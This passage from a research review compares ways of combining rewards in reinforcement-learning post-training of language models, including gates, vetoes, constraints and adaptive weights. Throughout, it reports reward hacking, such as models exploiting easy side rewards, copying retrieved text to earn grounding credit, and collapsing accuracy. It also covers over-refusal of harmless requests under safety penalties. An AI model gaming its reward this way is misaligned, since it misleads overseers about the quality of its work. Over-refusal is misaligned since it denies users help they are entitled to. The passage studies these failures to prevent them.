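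A penalty that is too strong can still make a model less useful. With $\lambda$ fixed at 30, the cost model scored every answer as safe, but many answers became much less helpful. When $\lambda$ varied between 3 and 10 during training, many answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) remained unsafe. In theory, a larger $\lambda$ should reduce helpfulness only slightly more, because the penalty disappears once the average cost is below the limit. But training estimates that average from a limited batch of answers, so a large penalty may push the average cost well below the limit.

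The old cost model shows how a cutoff can fail on real data. On 1,000 labelled answers, it flagged all 534 unsafe ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, so a gate that gave flagged answers no credit would reject 91% of the safe answers. The model flagged one refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", apparently because of those words. The new cost model flagged only 22 of the safe answers but missed eight of the unsafe ones.

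The contrast may exaggerate the old model's weakness. Dai and colleagues reported that their combined cost model classified about 86% of answers correctly, whereas these counts imply 58%. The two tests may have used different cutoffs or versions of the model, and with a better cutoff the model could have classified many more of the safe answers correctly.

Pandit and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF and with two versions of SACPO, which aligns a model in steps. These comparisons do not include weighted sums with a range of weights, so they cannot show whether the fixed penalty works better than a well-chosen weight.

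### The price of a refusal in 2026 reward designs

More recent papers pay closer attention to what a refusal earns. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a deliberately lopsided reward for models that read images and text. On a risky request, refusing earns 3 and answering earns −3. On a harmless request, refusing earns −1.5 and answering earns 1.5. If a model can't tell which kind of request it has received, and the probability of risk is $p$, refusing pays better when

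$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

For prompts labelled ambiguous, the reward is 2 for refusing and 0.5 for answering, whatever the image shows. This encourages the model to refuse even when the request is more likely to be harmless. A second version lowers the reward for refusing these prompts to −0.2, so answering scores higher.

A weighted sum can include a separate penalty for refusing harmless inputs. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) combines this penalty with weighted scores for safety, helpfulness and efficiency to train models to ask clarifying questions about potentially unsafe requests. In early experiments with similar weights on safety and the refusal penalty, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers then gave safety a much larger weight. They also kept the weight on efficiency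 small, because in earlier designs the reward for short conversations had discouraged the model from asking about risky requests.

*AUDITPLAN* (2026) combines a gate with a sum. The model first writes a plan that identifies the threat in a prompt, and the main part of the reward depends on both the plan and the answer:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
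| Well formed but wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

A model that refuses everything without recognizing the threat loses half a point, which is meant to discourage blanket refusal. But if the plan is wrong, this part of the reward scores an unsafe answer higher than a safe one. The total also includes separate weighted terms for safety, usefulness and format, so even with the gate, the weights must be chosen carefully to make the safety term large enough to reverse that half-point difference.

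### Whether a tuned sum can reach the same point

In theory, a weighted sum with the right weight gives the same result as a limit on average cost. Suppose constrained training includes a KL penalty and reaches its optimum, with the constraint's multiplier settling at $\lambda^*$. If some policy can keep average cost strictly below the limit, the weighted sum $r - \lambda^* c$ has the same optimum.

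Mu and colleagues' results partly support this reply. They changed the model's levels of safety and over-refusal by adjusting the weights on their rule scores, without any gate. In Beigi and colleagues' earlier experiments, subtracting a hacking score with a fixed weight also worked about as well as constraining the score.

*Safe RLHF* provides the main evidence against the claim that a well-chosen fixed weight would work as well as a multiplier adjusted during training, since none of the seven fixed weights it tested matched the multiplier. The best weight could still lie between the values tested, but real training may also stop short of the optimum, and the result then depends on the path training took. In the simplified model of Li and colleagues, the behaviour a weighted sum ends up favouring can depend on the starting policy as well as the weight. The best weight can also change as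 a model improves. By the third round of *Safe RLHF*, the model was already safe enough that training mostly maintained its safety while improving helpfulness, whereas a fixed weight would have kept pushing for lower harmfulness scores.

The theoretical equivalence doesn't cover overrides and gates, which act on individual answers instead of the average. In the frozen-program example, a threshold of 0.15 handled both requests correctly, but no single weight did. Xu and colleagues similarly argue against using one weight everywhere, because weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10% may suit ordinary prompts but produce risky answers to dangerous ones.

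A sum can avoid this problem if its terms depend on the kind of request, as they do in rule-based rewards. Training then relies on correct labels for the prompts. In Mu and colleagues' data, human labels agreed with 85% of the automatic labels for harmless requests and 90% of those for requests that call for a firm refusal. A wrong label can make the sum reward refusing a harmless request, just as a mistaken safety tag can under *Llama 2*'s override.

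## Reports from working systems

In 2026, the developers of a search agent, an image generator and a chess model each reported that adding rewards together had worked badly and that a gate or veto worked better. They found these failures while developing their systems, so the exploits are realistic, but few of their runs differ only in how the rewards were combined.

### A search agent rewarded for good habits

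Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. With a reward for correct answers alone, accuracy levelled off below that of a smaller published agent. To teach better search habits, Verma switched to a weighted sum of five terms:

$$R = F_1 + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A .$$

$F_1$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. $G$ rewards grounding, which is overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages. The other terms penalize the number of searches ($C$), repeated queries ($D$) and malformed tool calls ($A$).

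The table shows how the run went. Exact match is the share of held-out questions where the answer matches the reference exactly.

| Step | Training score | Exact match | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Answers grew until they were cut off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit doubled |

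A rate of about one search per question suggests a different shortcut from the one Verma describes, in which the model searched a lot to look diligent. A model that searches once and copies words from whatever comes back earns the grounding reward and avoids the penalties for extra and repeated searches.

Doubling the length limit did not help, so Verma blames the structure of the reward and argues that new weights would only have moved the exploit elsewhere. The account of the collapse includes no run that tested this.

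### The smooth gate and its ablation

Verma's fix multiplies the four behavioural terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\bigl(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A\bigr).$$

The gate is 0.052 when $F_1$ is 0.1, 0.311 when it is 0.5, and 0.731 when it is 1. The logistic function $\sigma$ only rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over the whole range, so the gate is roughly proportional to $F_1$, much like the smooth gate of Li and colleagues. Its practical benefit over a hard gate is that a partly correct answer still earns some credit for good habits. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward.

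When $F_1$ is zero, the gate also cancels the penalties, so the reward is zero whether the model searched once or twenty times. A later chapter of the book recommends keeping penalties for malformed and repeated actions outside the gate.

The final system also included Clip-Cov, a stabilizer that excludes from each update the tiny share of tokens that most strongly combine high probability with high advantage. Reinforcing these tokens makes the model's outputs less varied, and eventually it stops trying alternatives. Verma then changed parts of the system one at a time.

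| Variant | Reported result |
|---|---|
| $F_1$ alone | Searched excessively and collapsed, stopped around step 600 |
| Weighted sum without the gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate without Clip-Cov | Survived, but accuracy swung up and down |
| Gate fixed at a constant value | Worst of the four |

Training with the weighted sum collapsed in the original run but not in this test, which presumably kept Clip-Cov. A run with the gated reward and no Clip-Cov also didn't collapse. Either the gate or Clip-Cov may therefore have been enough to prevent the collapse. Verma similarly concludes that gating improved the quality of training but was not needed to prevent collapse.

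The result for the constant gate is harder to interpret. Taken literally, a constant gate multiplies the behavioural terms by the same number for every answer, so the reward is still a weighted sum, with different weights. If so, two weighted sums gave noticeably different results, either because the weights mattered or by chance. The book gives no accuracy figures for these variants.

Stopping the weighted-sum run early might also have provided much of the benefit. Verma reports an average exact match of 28.2% for the gated agent across six benchmarks, compared with 33.9% for the published agent. The weighted-sum run had already reached 26.8% at step 500, although the two evaluations may not be comparable.

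Verma also tried normalizing the five terms separately before adding them, an approach similar to Liu and colleagues'. None of the four versions beat the gated reward. Verma's explanation is that putting every term on the same scale gave correctness no more influence than a minor term such as repeated queries. But one version crashed and another ran out of memory, so this was not a reliable test of the method.

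### A gate that never opens

A gate gives no learning signal when every attempt fails it. Verma credits the search agent's success partly to $F_1$, whose partial credit let a meaningful share of attempts pass the gate. For tasks where almost every attempt scores zero, the suggested remedies are to train on example solutions first, give partial credit, or start with easier problems.

For agents that fill in web forms, Verma recommends gating only some of the rewards:

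| Type of reward | When it counts |
|---|---|
| Valid tool calls, safety, avoiding loops | Always |
| Progress, such as a field with the correct value | When a program confirms the change |
| Efficiency, such as fewer steps | After success or confirmed progress |

Checking the page's state matters because a model rewarded for each action could fill in fields forever without submitting the form. Verma offers this as design advice and does not compare it with other reward designs.

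The book's closest practical example is a coding agent based on Qwen3-14B, which at first earned a reward only when its bug fix passed the tests. Within about 30 steps, its outputs shrank to around four tokens. After several changes, including Clip-Cov and partial rewards, a later version trained stably for 146 steps but still did not learn. Verma concludes that the tasks were too hard for a model of that size. The first run had no gate, but its reward depended on rare successes in the same way as a gated reward.

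### A veto on image exploits

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight image generator, with three rewards. One came from a reward model that predicted which images people would prefer. The other two came from a judge model that checked whether the image contained what the prompt specified and, on prompts that required strict adherence, whether it added anything unwanted. The researchers normalized the three rewards separately and added them with equal weights.

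They then examined 205 failures of the trained model and found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They built a detector for each exploit and trained a second model with a veto:

$$z' = z - v\,\max(z, 0),$$

where $z$ is the normalized preference score and $v$ is 1 if a relevant detector flags the image and 0 otherwise. A flagged image with a score of 1.2 gets 0, while one with a score of −0.8 keeps it. Setting all flagged scores to zero would have raised the second image's reward.

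Ban and colleagues made the veto one-sided so that the detectors would not become a new target for optimization. An image earns nothing for avoiding an exploit, so the model can't increase its reward by learning to satisfy the detectors instead of making better images. Rubicon's veto removes the whole reward, but here a flagged image keeps its scores for following the prompt and can still earn more than a clean one.

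The next table compares the veto with adding the detectors' verdicts as another reward. For each of two preference rewards, it shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's image to the original model's.

| Use of the detectors | Arena reward model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added as a reward with weight 1 | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto did much better than the added reward, including under a second judge model, but no better overall than training without detectors. It may have changed what the model did well, since clean text accounted for 9% of the model's wins with the veto and 3% without detectors. The main results don't include how often each exploit occurred before and after the veto.

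The added reward was also a weak baseline, because the researchers tested only one weight. If they normalized the detectors' verdicts like the other rewards, a weight of 1 could penalize flagged images very heavily. For example, if the detectors flag 5% of images, the standard deviation of the yes-or-no verdict is about 0.22, and dividing by it creates a gap of 4.6 between clean and flagged images. The veto would subtract only 1.2 from an image with a preference score of 1.2. A smaller weight might have removed much of the difference between the two methods.

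A veto can also do harm when it applies to the wrong prompts. Photorealism is an exploit only if the user wanted a different style, so a language model selected the relevant detectors for each prompt in advance. Without this step, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 55.9% with the Arena reward but barely changed with PickScore.

Ban and colleagues report the best of five checkpoints for each run, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts they used for the results. This can hide reward hacking that develops late in training. Their strongest version of FLUX.2-dev averaged the weights of the models trained with and without the veto. In blind votes by users of a public leaderboard, it scored 1202, compared with 1190 for the model without detectors and 1133 for the original. The margin of error was about 13 points, so the votes provide little evidence that the veto helped.

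### Legal moves before good moves

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves, with legality as a precondition for any other reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the move is illegal or unreadable, or the model wrongly claims checkmate} \\ 1 & \text{if it correctly identifies checkmate} \\ e^{-\ell/120} & \text{for any other legal move.} \end{cases}$$

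Here $\ell$ is how much worse the move is than the best move found by the chess engine Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses half a pawn earns 0.66, and one that loses five pawns earns about 0.02.

Kshirsagar first trained a model on a weighted sum. The model reportedly learned to exploit the easy legality reward and made worse moves than before reinforcement learning. But the paper gives no results, weights or training length for that run, so it offers an anecdote and an argument for gating but no measured comparison.

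The two rewards may also differ less than they appear to. An illegal move has no quality to measure, so a sum would presumably give it zero for quality. With equal weights and the same quality measure, the sum is 0 for an illegal move and $1 + e^{-\ell/120}$ for a legal one. Subtracting 1 from both values gives the gated reward, except for checkmate claims, and subtracting a constant from every reward has no effect under GRPO. If the gate did work better, the likely reasons are different weights or another change that the paper does not describe.

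This gate also reverses the order used in most of the others, making the harder reward, for a good move, depend on the easier one, for a legal move. The model still gains a full point for replacing an illegal move with a terrible legal one, so it can improve its reward a great deal without playing well.

The results fit this pattern. Each row shows one model before and after gated training, tested on the same 100 positions. The second model did its intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of words.

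| Model | Legal moves | Stockfish's top move | False checkmate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 38% → 52% | 9% → 10% | 28 → 0 |
| Reasoning in vectors | 48% → 61% | 10% → 9% | 19 → 0 |

After training, the models played legal moves more often and stopped falsely claiming checkmate, but they did not find the best move more often. On 42 positions where the second model played a legal move both before and after training, the median change in move quality was zero.

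The models at least passed the gate often enough to learn. At the start, 38% of the first model's moves were legal, and training sampled four answers per position. If each answer had that chance of being legal, only about 15% of the groups of four would contain no legal move.

### What a single run can establish

Long development runs can expose problems that shorter experiments miss. The search agent still looked successful at step 500, the point at which Li and colleagues ended their main maths runs. Developers also find exploits that nobody planned, as Ban and colleagues did when they examined their model's failures.

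These reports are much weaker as comparisons between rules. None describes a search over the weights of the sum it rejected, and the chess and image results come from one training run per version. Verma calculates how many runs a reliable comparison would need:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2 s^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per version, $s$ is the standard deviation between repeated runs, and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the 5-point standard deviation that Verma measured, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs per version, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

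The evaluation scores are also uncertain. Two tests of the same version of the search agent, each with 500 questions per benchmark, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy under the weighted sum. The agent's later collapse is too severe for such a gap to explain, but the ranking of the variants could easily change if the runs were repeated.

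## Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies differ in how hard their tasks were, how carefully they tuned the weighted sum and what they measured. The table lists the main studies that compared a weighted sum of rewards for different goals with another rule for combining them. A dash means the number of repeated runs is unclear.

| Study | Rule tested | Weighted baseline | Weightings tried | Training runs | Gold score | Finding |
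|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gate, minimum, constraint | Equal; 0.9 and 0.1 | 2, plus a sweep in one setting | 1 per setting | Held-out correctness | Gate far ahead on hard tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | Gate | Side weight 0.25 to 1 | 4 | No repeats reported | Held-out accuracy | Gate slightly more accurate, answers longer |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Grouped criteria | Original and reweighted sums | 2 | 3 | Physician criteria | Grouping recovers a third of the loss |
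| Lv and colleagues | Hard gate, soft adjustment | Rubric weights | 1 | 3 | None independent of the rubrics | Hard gate worse, soft adjustment better |
| *Transforming and Combining Rewards* | Logical AND | Best sum on a grid | 9 | – | Larger reward model | AND better at equal KL divergence |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Constraints | Sum tuned on initial runs | 10 | 5 | Other text metrics | Two of three constraints better |
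| *Safe RLHF* | Constraint | Fixed penalty on harm | 7 | – | GPT-4 comparisons | Constraint better than all seven |
| Williams | Minimum and five others | Weights fitted to preferences | 1 | – | GPT-4-Turbo's preference | No clear difference |
| Verma | Smooth gate | Five-term sum | 1 | 1 | Held-out exact match | Sum collapsed, but not in a later test |
| Ban and colleagues | Veto | Detector added as a reward | 1 | 1 | Judge model's preference | Veto better than added reward |

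### How far the weights were tuned

The gate's lead over the weighted sum is largest where researchers tried the fewest weights. With the brevity reward on Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues' gate beat a sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 by 37 points of pass@4. Liu and colleagues tried four weights for both the gate and the sum, and with separate normalization the best gate beat the best sum by 2 points of accuracy. Both teams varied the weight on its own, but neither tried a side weight below 0.1.

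Yuan and colleagues show how a baseline can be too weak even after some adjustment of its weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems with rewards for correctness, format and length. With equal weights, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5%. Raising correctness from a third of the total weight to half brought accuracy back to only 45.9%. No fixed-weight run gave correctness more than half the total weight, and at half, a wrong answer that meets the format and length goals still gets the same reward as a correct answer that meets neither.

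Their own method, adaptive multi-reward projection, recalculates the weights during training. With its default settings for maths, the weight of reward $i$ is proportional to

$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\right)\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\ln\!\left(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\right),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the reward's recent average, $\bar\mu$ the mean of these averages across all rewards, $\sigma_i$ the reward's standard deviation and $\Delta_i$ its latest change. The three factors favour rewards that lag behind the others, vary a lot or have stopped improving. Yuan and colleagues call these factors gates, but they only set weights, and a wrong answer still earns its side rewards.

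Adaptive weighting raised accuracy to 60.7%, but part of the gain may come from giving correctness a larger weight, rather than from adjusting the weights during training. If 10% of answers are correct, 90% meet each side goal and no reward is changing, the formula gives correctness about 95% of the weight. Training with weights fixed at the adaptive run's averages would separate the effect of their size from the effect of changing them during training. Yuan and colleagues did not run that control or train on correctness alone, and their main results come from single runs.

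### Adaptive weights as a stronger baseline

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use a simpler rule. They set each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a yes-or-no reward with success probability $p$, this is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} .$$

If 10% of answers are correct and 90% are brief, the rule gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1. These weights failed in three of Li and colleagues' four maths settings. Because the rule calculates weights for a whole batch, group normalization can still cancel the effect of a side reward's small weight when a group has no correct answer.

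He and colleagues tested the method on tool calling with two Qwen2.5 models. It raised overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points over equal weights, depending on the model and normalization. They averaged four evaluations of each trained model, which does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The method added less than 3% to the time per training step, while an alternative that calculates a separate gradient for each reward added 159% to 189%.

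Adaptive rules can also give a faulty reward more weight because models rarely earn it. In the study by Li et al., about 5% of Qwen3-4B's maths answers were correct before training and 0.5% were negative. The formula from He et al. would give 76% of the weight to the useless reward for negative answers. A gate on correctness would stop that reward from influencing wrong answers.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) has the broadest comparison of weighting methods. "Interference" here means that one objective declines while another improves. Lu and Jiang tested nine existing methods, including an equal sum, a constraint and a smooth Tchebycheff method, which focuses on the objective with the worst shortfall. They also built COVER, a controller that raises an objective's weight when its reward becomes too weakly associated with the training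 update.

The experiments used maths problems and rewarded accuracy, a clear step-by-step layout and brevity. Ten methods were each run on three small models. Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the constraint and Tchebycheff methods reached about 44% accuracy, compared with about 42% for COVER, but their answers were three to four times as long.

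The ranking changed on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as writing a required number of words. There, the side rewards were for brevity and for "helpfulness", which was measured only by word count, up to 150 words. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Instructions followed | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.904 |
| Constraint | 0.755 | 0.736 | 0.582 |
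| Tchebycheff | 0.241 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| COVER | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.890 |
| COVER's average weights, held fixed | 0.676 | 0.764 | 0.863 |

The constraint method followed the most instructions but missed its brevity target of 0.85, while the Tchebycheff method collapsed to one-token answers. The last row is the control that Yuan and colleagues' study lacked. Changing the weights during training improved instruction following by 3.8 points over three seeds, with a small loss in helpfulness, so timing had at most a modest effect.

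On maths, COVER's strongest setting raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, but it also raised accuracy's share of the weight to 74%. Lu and Jiang did not test a similarly large fixed weight on maths. None of these three studies of adaptive weighting included a gate, so they cannot show whether a gate would beat a good adaptive weighted sum.

### How much easier the side reward is

Li and colleagues' equally weighted sum collapsed on hard maths, where fewer than 1% of the starting models' answers were both correct and brief. Liu and colleagues' equally weighted sum slightly improved accuracy, with a starting model that already met the length limit in nearly half of its answers.

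Lu and Jiang come closest to varying difficulty alone. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with the same three equally weighted rewards on two sets of maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy ended at 84.8%, 5 points below its peak. On the harder MATH-500 set, it ended at 35.8%, 15 points below its peak. The two sets differ in more than difficulty, and the GSM8K result comes from one run.

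Their brevity reward also became stricter as training went on. An answer earned the reward if it was shorter than the average of all training answers so far, so the model could keep gaining by writing less. A fixed limit, like the one Liu and colleagues used, creates no further pressure to shorten answers once they all meet it.

The main reward is sometimes easier to learn than the side reward. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, before the model had learned the required format. No easy side reward pulled the model away from correctness early on, which may be why all their weighting methods gave similar results.

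The starting model matters too. In Lu and Jiang's maths runs, 18 of the 19 cases of interference occurred on two Qwen2.5 models, and the other occurred with the equal sum on Qwen3-1.7B. Their theoretical analysis suggests that training is more likely to stall when a model rarely produces the best answer, but they could not test this directly because the calculation requires too much computation for large models.

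### Whether the rewards agree

The choice of rule for combining rewards should matter less when answers that score well on one reward tend to score well on the others. Yuan and colleagues found that adaptive weights beat equal weights by 23 points of accuracy in maths. When they trained the same model for helpfulness, correctness and coherence in open-ended answers, the gain was only 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Scores on those three qualities were highly correlated, but the tasks and types of reward also changed, so correlation is only one possible explanation for the smaller gain. It could also help explain Williams's null result.

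Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of agreement between rewards when they replaced the brevity reward with one for negative answers and kept the model and problems fixed. The new reward conflicts more with correctness, because correct answers can be brief but few of the problems have negative solutions. Yet on Qwen3-4B, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did much better with the reward for negative answers. Conflict between rewards therefore cannot explain the results by itself, though the change also affected how easily the model could find the shortcut.

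Lu and Jiang derive a way to measure agreement during training. After a small idealized update of size $\alpha$, the average of reward $k$ changes by approximately

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(r_k, R)\bigr],$$

where the covariance is over answers to prompt $x$ and $R$ is the total reward. A reward falls if answers with a high total tend to score poorly on it. On IFEval, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on about 42% of prompts but very slightly positive on average. The formula therefore predicts almost no change, yet helpfulness fell by 0.04 on its scale of 0 to 1. The mismatch was larger on MATH-500, where accuracy fell well below its peak even though almost no prompts had a negative covariance.

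A short calculation shows why the formula can miss reward hacking. Suppose a share $p$ of answers to one prompt is correct, $q$ is brief and $j$ is both. Under an unweighted sum, the covariance between correctness and the total is

$$p(1-p-q)+j .$$

This is never negative, because $j$ is at least zero and at least $p+q-1$. Yet in Li and colleagues' study, training with an equal sum of two such yes-or-no rewards sometimes reduced accuracy below the starting model's. The formula treats each answer and prompt separately, so it leaves out guessing habits that carry over from one problem to another.

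### Normalization

Changing the training algorithm can matter as much as changing the reward weights. The table gives the average maths accuracy that Yuan and colleagues reported for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which scored 55.9% before training.

| Training algorithm | Equal sum | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 60.7% |
| GRPO with separate normalization | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| PPO | 54.3% | 57.8% |

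Normalizing the rewards separately raised the equal sum's accuracy by 15 points without changing its weights, and cut adaptive weighting's lead from 23 points to less than 5. Adaptive weighting's accuracy under GRPO ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% as Yuan and colleagues varied its settings, so the remaining lead is hard to distinguish from the effect of those settings. The equal sum also did better under PPO, which does not normalize rewards within a group, but PPO also uses a value model, which makes the comparison less direct.

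Normalizing the rewards separately did not fix Li and colleagues' hard maths runs, probably because so few answers met both goals. In their simplified model, the action that favours the side reward takes over unless the chance of earning both rewards is at least 0.09 when the main success rate is 0.95, or at least 0.49 when it is 0.8. Yuan and colleagues gave the full length reward to answers of up to 2,800 tokens, which made meeting both goals much easier than it was under Li and colleagues' 200-token limit.

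These declines have causes other than group normalization. Lu and Jiang found interference in 19 of 30 maths runs with REINFORCE++, which normalizes across the whole batch, and in 21 of 30 with GRPO. Several studies have varied normalization with equal weights, but none has tested small side weights with Dr.GRPO on hard problems, where theory predicts the weighted sum will help most.

### How long training ran

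A study that stops early can miss most of the damage from reward hacking. Verma's weighted-sum agent, for example, looked successful at step 500 but collapsed after step 1,000. Lu and Jiang tracked accuracy on MATH-500 over three seeds and included a model trained on accuracy alone.

| Training reward | Steps 20–40 | End of training (step 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 50.6% | 53.5% |
| Equal sum of three rewards | 46.5% | 35.9% |

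The side rewards appear to lower scores by 4 points early in training and by almost 18 points at the end. Each row follows the same runs, so only the amount of training changes. The test set had only 100 problems, so individual scores are noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The decline can also be sudden. In Yuan and colleagues' equal-weight run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 between steps 35 and 40, while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%. Some remedies only delay the decline. With COVER's strongest setting, accuracy began to fall after about step 100 instead of step 30.

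### Whether the gating signal is reliable

Li and colleagues gated on an exact check of the final answer and found a large benefit, while Lv and colleagues gated on a judge's verdicts and got worse results than with the weighted sum. The number of checks may matter as well as their accuracy. If a judge correctly recognizes each satisfied prerequisite 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a response that satisfies all four prerequisites of a hard gate keeps its credit only 66% of the time.

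Developers may also gate on the wrong reward. Li and colleagues chose their gating reward using 300-step trials. In maths, side rewards moved the two Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as far from their starting point as correctness did. They measured this distance by reverse KL divergence, which uses answers from the newly trained model. If they had used the starting model's answers instead, they would have chosen brevity over correctness for Qwen3-4B.

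No study here has trained models with both a gate and a weighted sum, using the same main reward and changing only that reward's error rate. The coding benchmark study with deliberately flipped labels varied a monitor's errors, but it compared a penalty with discarding answers.

### Hacking or average quality

The choice of measure can reverse a result even for the same models. Yuan and colleagues report an overall score that averages accuracy, format and length. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the equal sum scored 75.4 overall and adaptive weighting 66.8, even though adaptive weighting was 23 points more accurate. The average lets high format and length scores make up for low accuracy, which is what the researchers wanted to prevent.

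Their results on answering questions with citations are also hard to interpret, because the training reward and the test score came from the same kind of automatic check. With Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive weighting raised correctness on one set of long-form questions from 21.7% before training to 65.3%, while equal weights lowered it to 14.8%. The increase could reflect better answers, exploitation of the check or both.

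Differences in measurement may also explain why Williams found no clear difference between the rules, while *Transforming and Combining Rewards* found one. Only the second study tracked a gold score as the models moved further from their starting point, although the two studies also used different models and rewards.

### The precedent from multi-task learning

Researchers have had a similar dispute about multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) found that, in supervised and reinforcement learning, a plain sum of task losses with standard regularization matched or beat specialized methods for balancing them. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al., 2022) found that such methods offered no better trade-offs between tasks than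 tuned fixed weights did in translation and vision.

This precedent applies most directly to adaptive weighting. It is a reason to ask whether Yuan and colleagues' gain would hold up against better fixed weights, and Lu and Jiang's small timing effect on IFEval is consistent with it.

The multi-task results apply less to gates, which change what an answer earns rather than how training balances the same losses. In those studies, the researchers wanted the network to do well on every task, but a reward for brevity or negative answers can keep rising while the model gets worse at its main job. In supervised learning, the correct examples also stay in the training data even if the network performs badly, whereas a language model in reinforcement learning writes its own training answers. Once it starts guessing, it may stop producing the correct solutions it needs to learn from.

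### A decisive experiment

A maths task with known answers would suit a direct test, because researchers could add errors to the training checker and still measure true accuracy. The core design could look like this:

| Feature | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Rules | Weighted sum, gate, correctness alone |
| Side weight divided by main weight | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 |
| Normalization | GRPO, Dr.GRPO |
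| Starting accuracy | About 5%, 25%, 60% |
| Length limit | Half of the starting model's correct answers meet it |
| Errors in the correctness check | None; 5% and 20% of wrong answers accepted |
| Seeds | 3 for tuning, 16 new ones for the final comparison |
| Training length | At least 1,500 steps |

The gate would use the same weights as the sum, so $\lambda$ would equal the side-to-main ratio. At each ratio, the two rules would then give identical rewards to correct answers and differ only on wrong answers that meet the side goal. Researchers would also choose the best ratio for each rule separately, using true accuracy on validation problems at a required level of brevity, because a gate may work best with a larger side weight than a sum does.

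Tuning the sum and the gate without checker errors would take 180 runs: two rules, five ratios, two kinds of normalization, three difficulty levels and three seeds. Using a small model would keep the compute manageable. The final comparison could also include the minimum, a constraint and adaptive weighting, after similar tuning. Testing a second, stricter length limit would show how the results change when correct answers rarely meet the limit.

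The number of final seeds needed depends on how much repeated runs vary. In Lu and Jiang's equal-sum runs, the standard deviation of final accuracy was about 5 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so by Verma's formula 16 runs per rule should usually detect a 5-point difference. The standard deviation was 21 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, so detecting even a 10-point difference would take about 70 runs per rule. When some runs collapse and others do not, the share that collapse is more informative than the average accuracy.

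Researchers could isolate the effect of checker errors by keeping the chosen weights fixed and applying the same errors under both rules. They could spread the errors randomly in one version and, in another, concentrate them on a recognizable type of problem, where a model could learn to exploit them. They could also test the effect of rejecting some correct answers, since false rejections caused trouble for Lv and colleagues' hard gate.

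Researchers would record true accuracy, brevity, short wrong answers and the reward–gold gap at regular checkpoints. They would compare true accuracy at equal brevity, so that a rule could not win just by allowing longer answers. If the gate's lead disappeared with small side weights under Dr.GRPO, poor tuning and normalization would explain most of it. If the lead remained on hard problems after both rules were tuned, giving side rewards to wrong answers would be the more likely cause.
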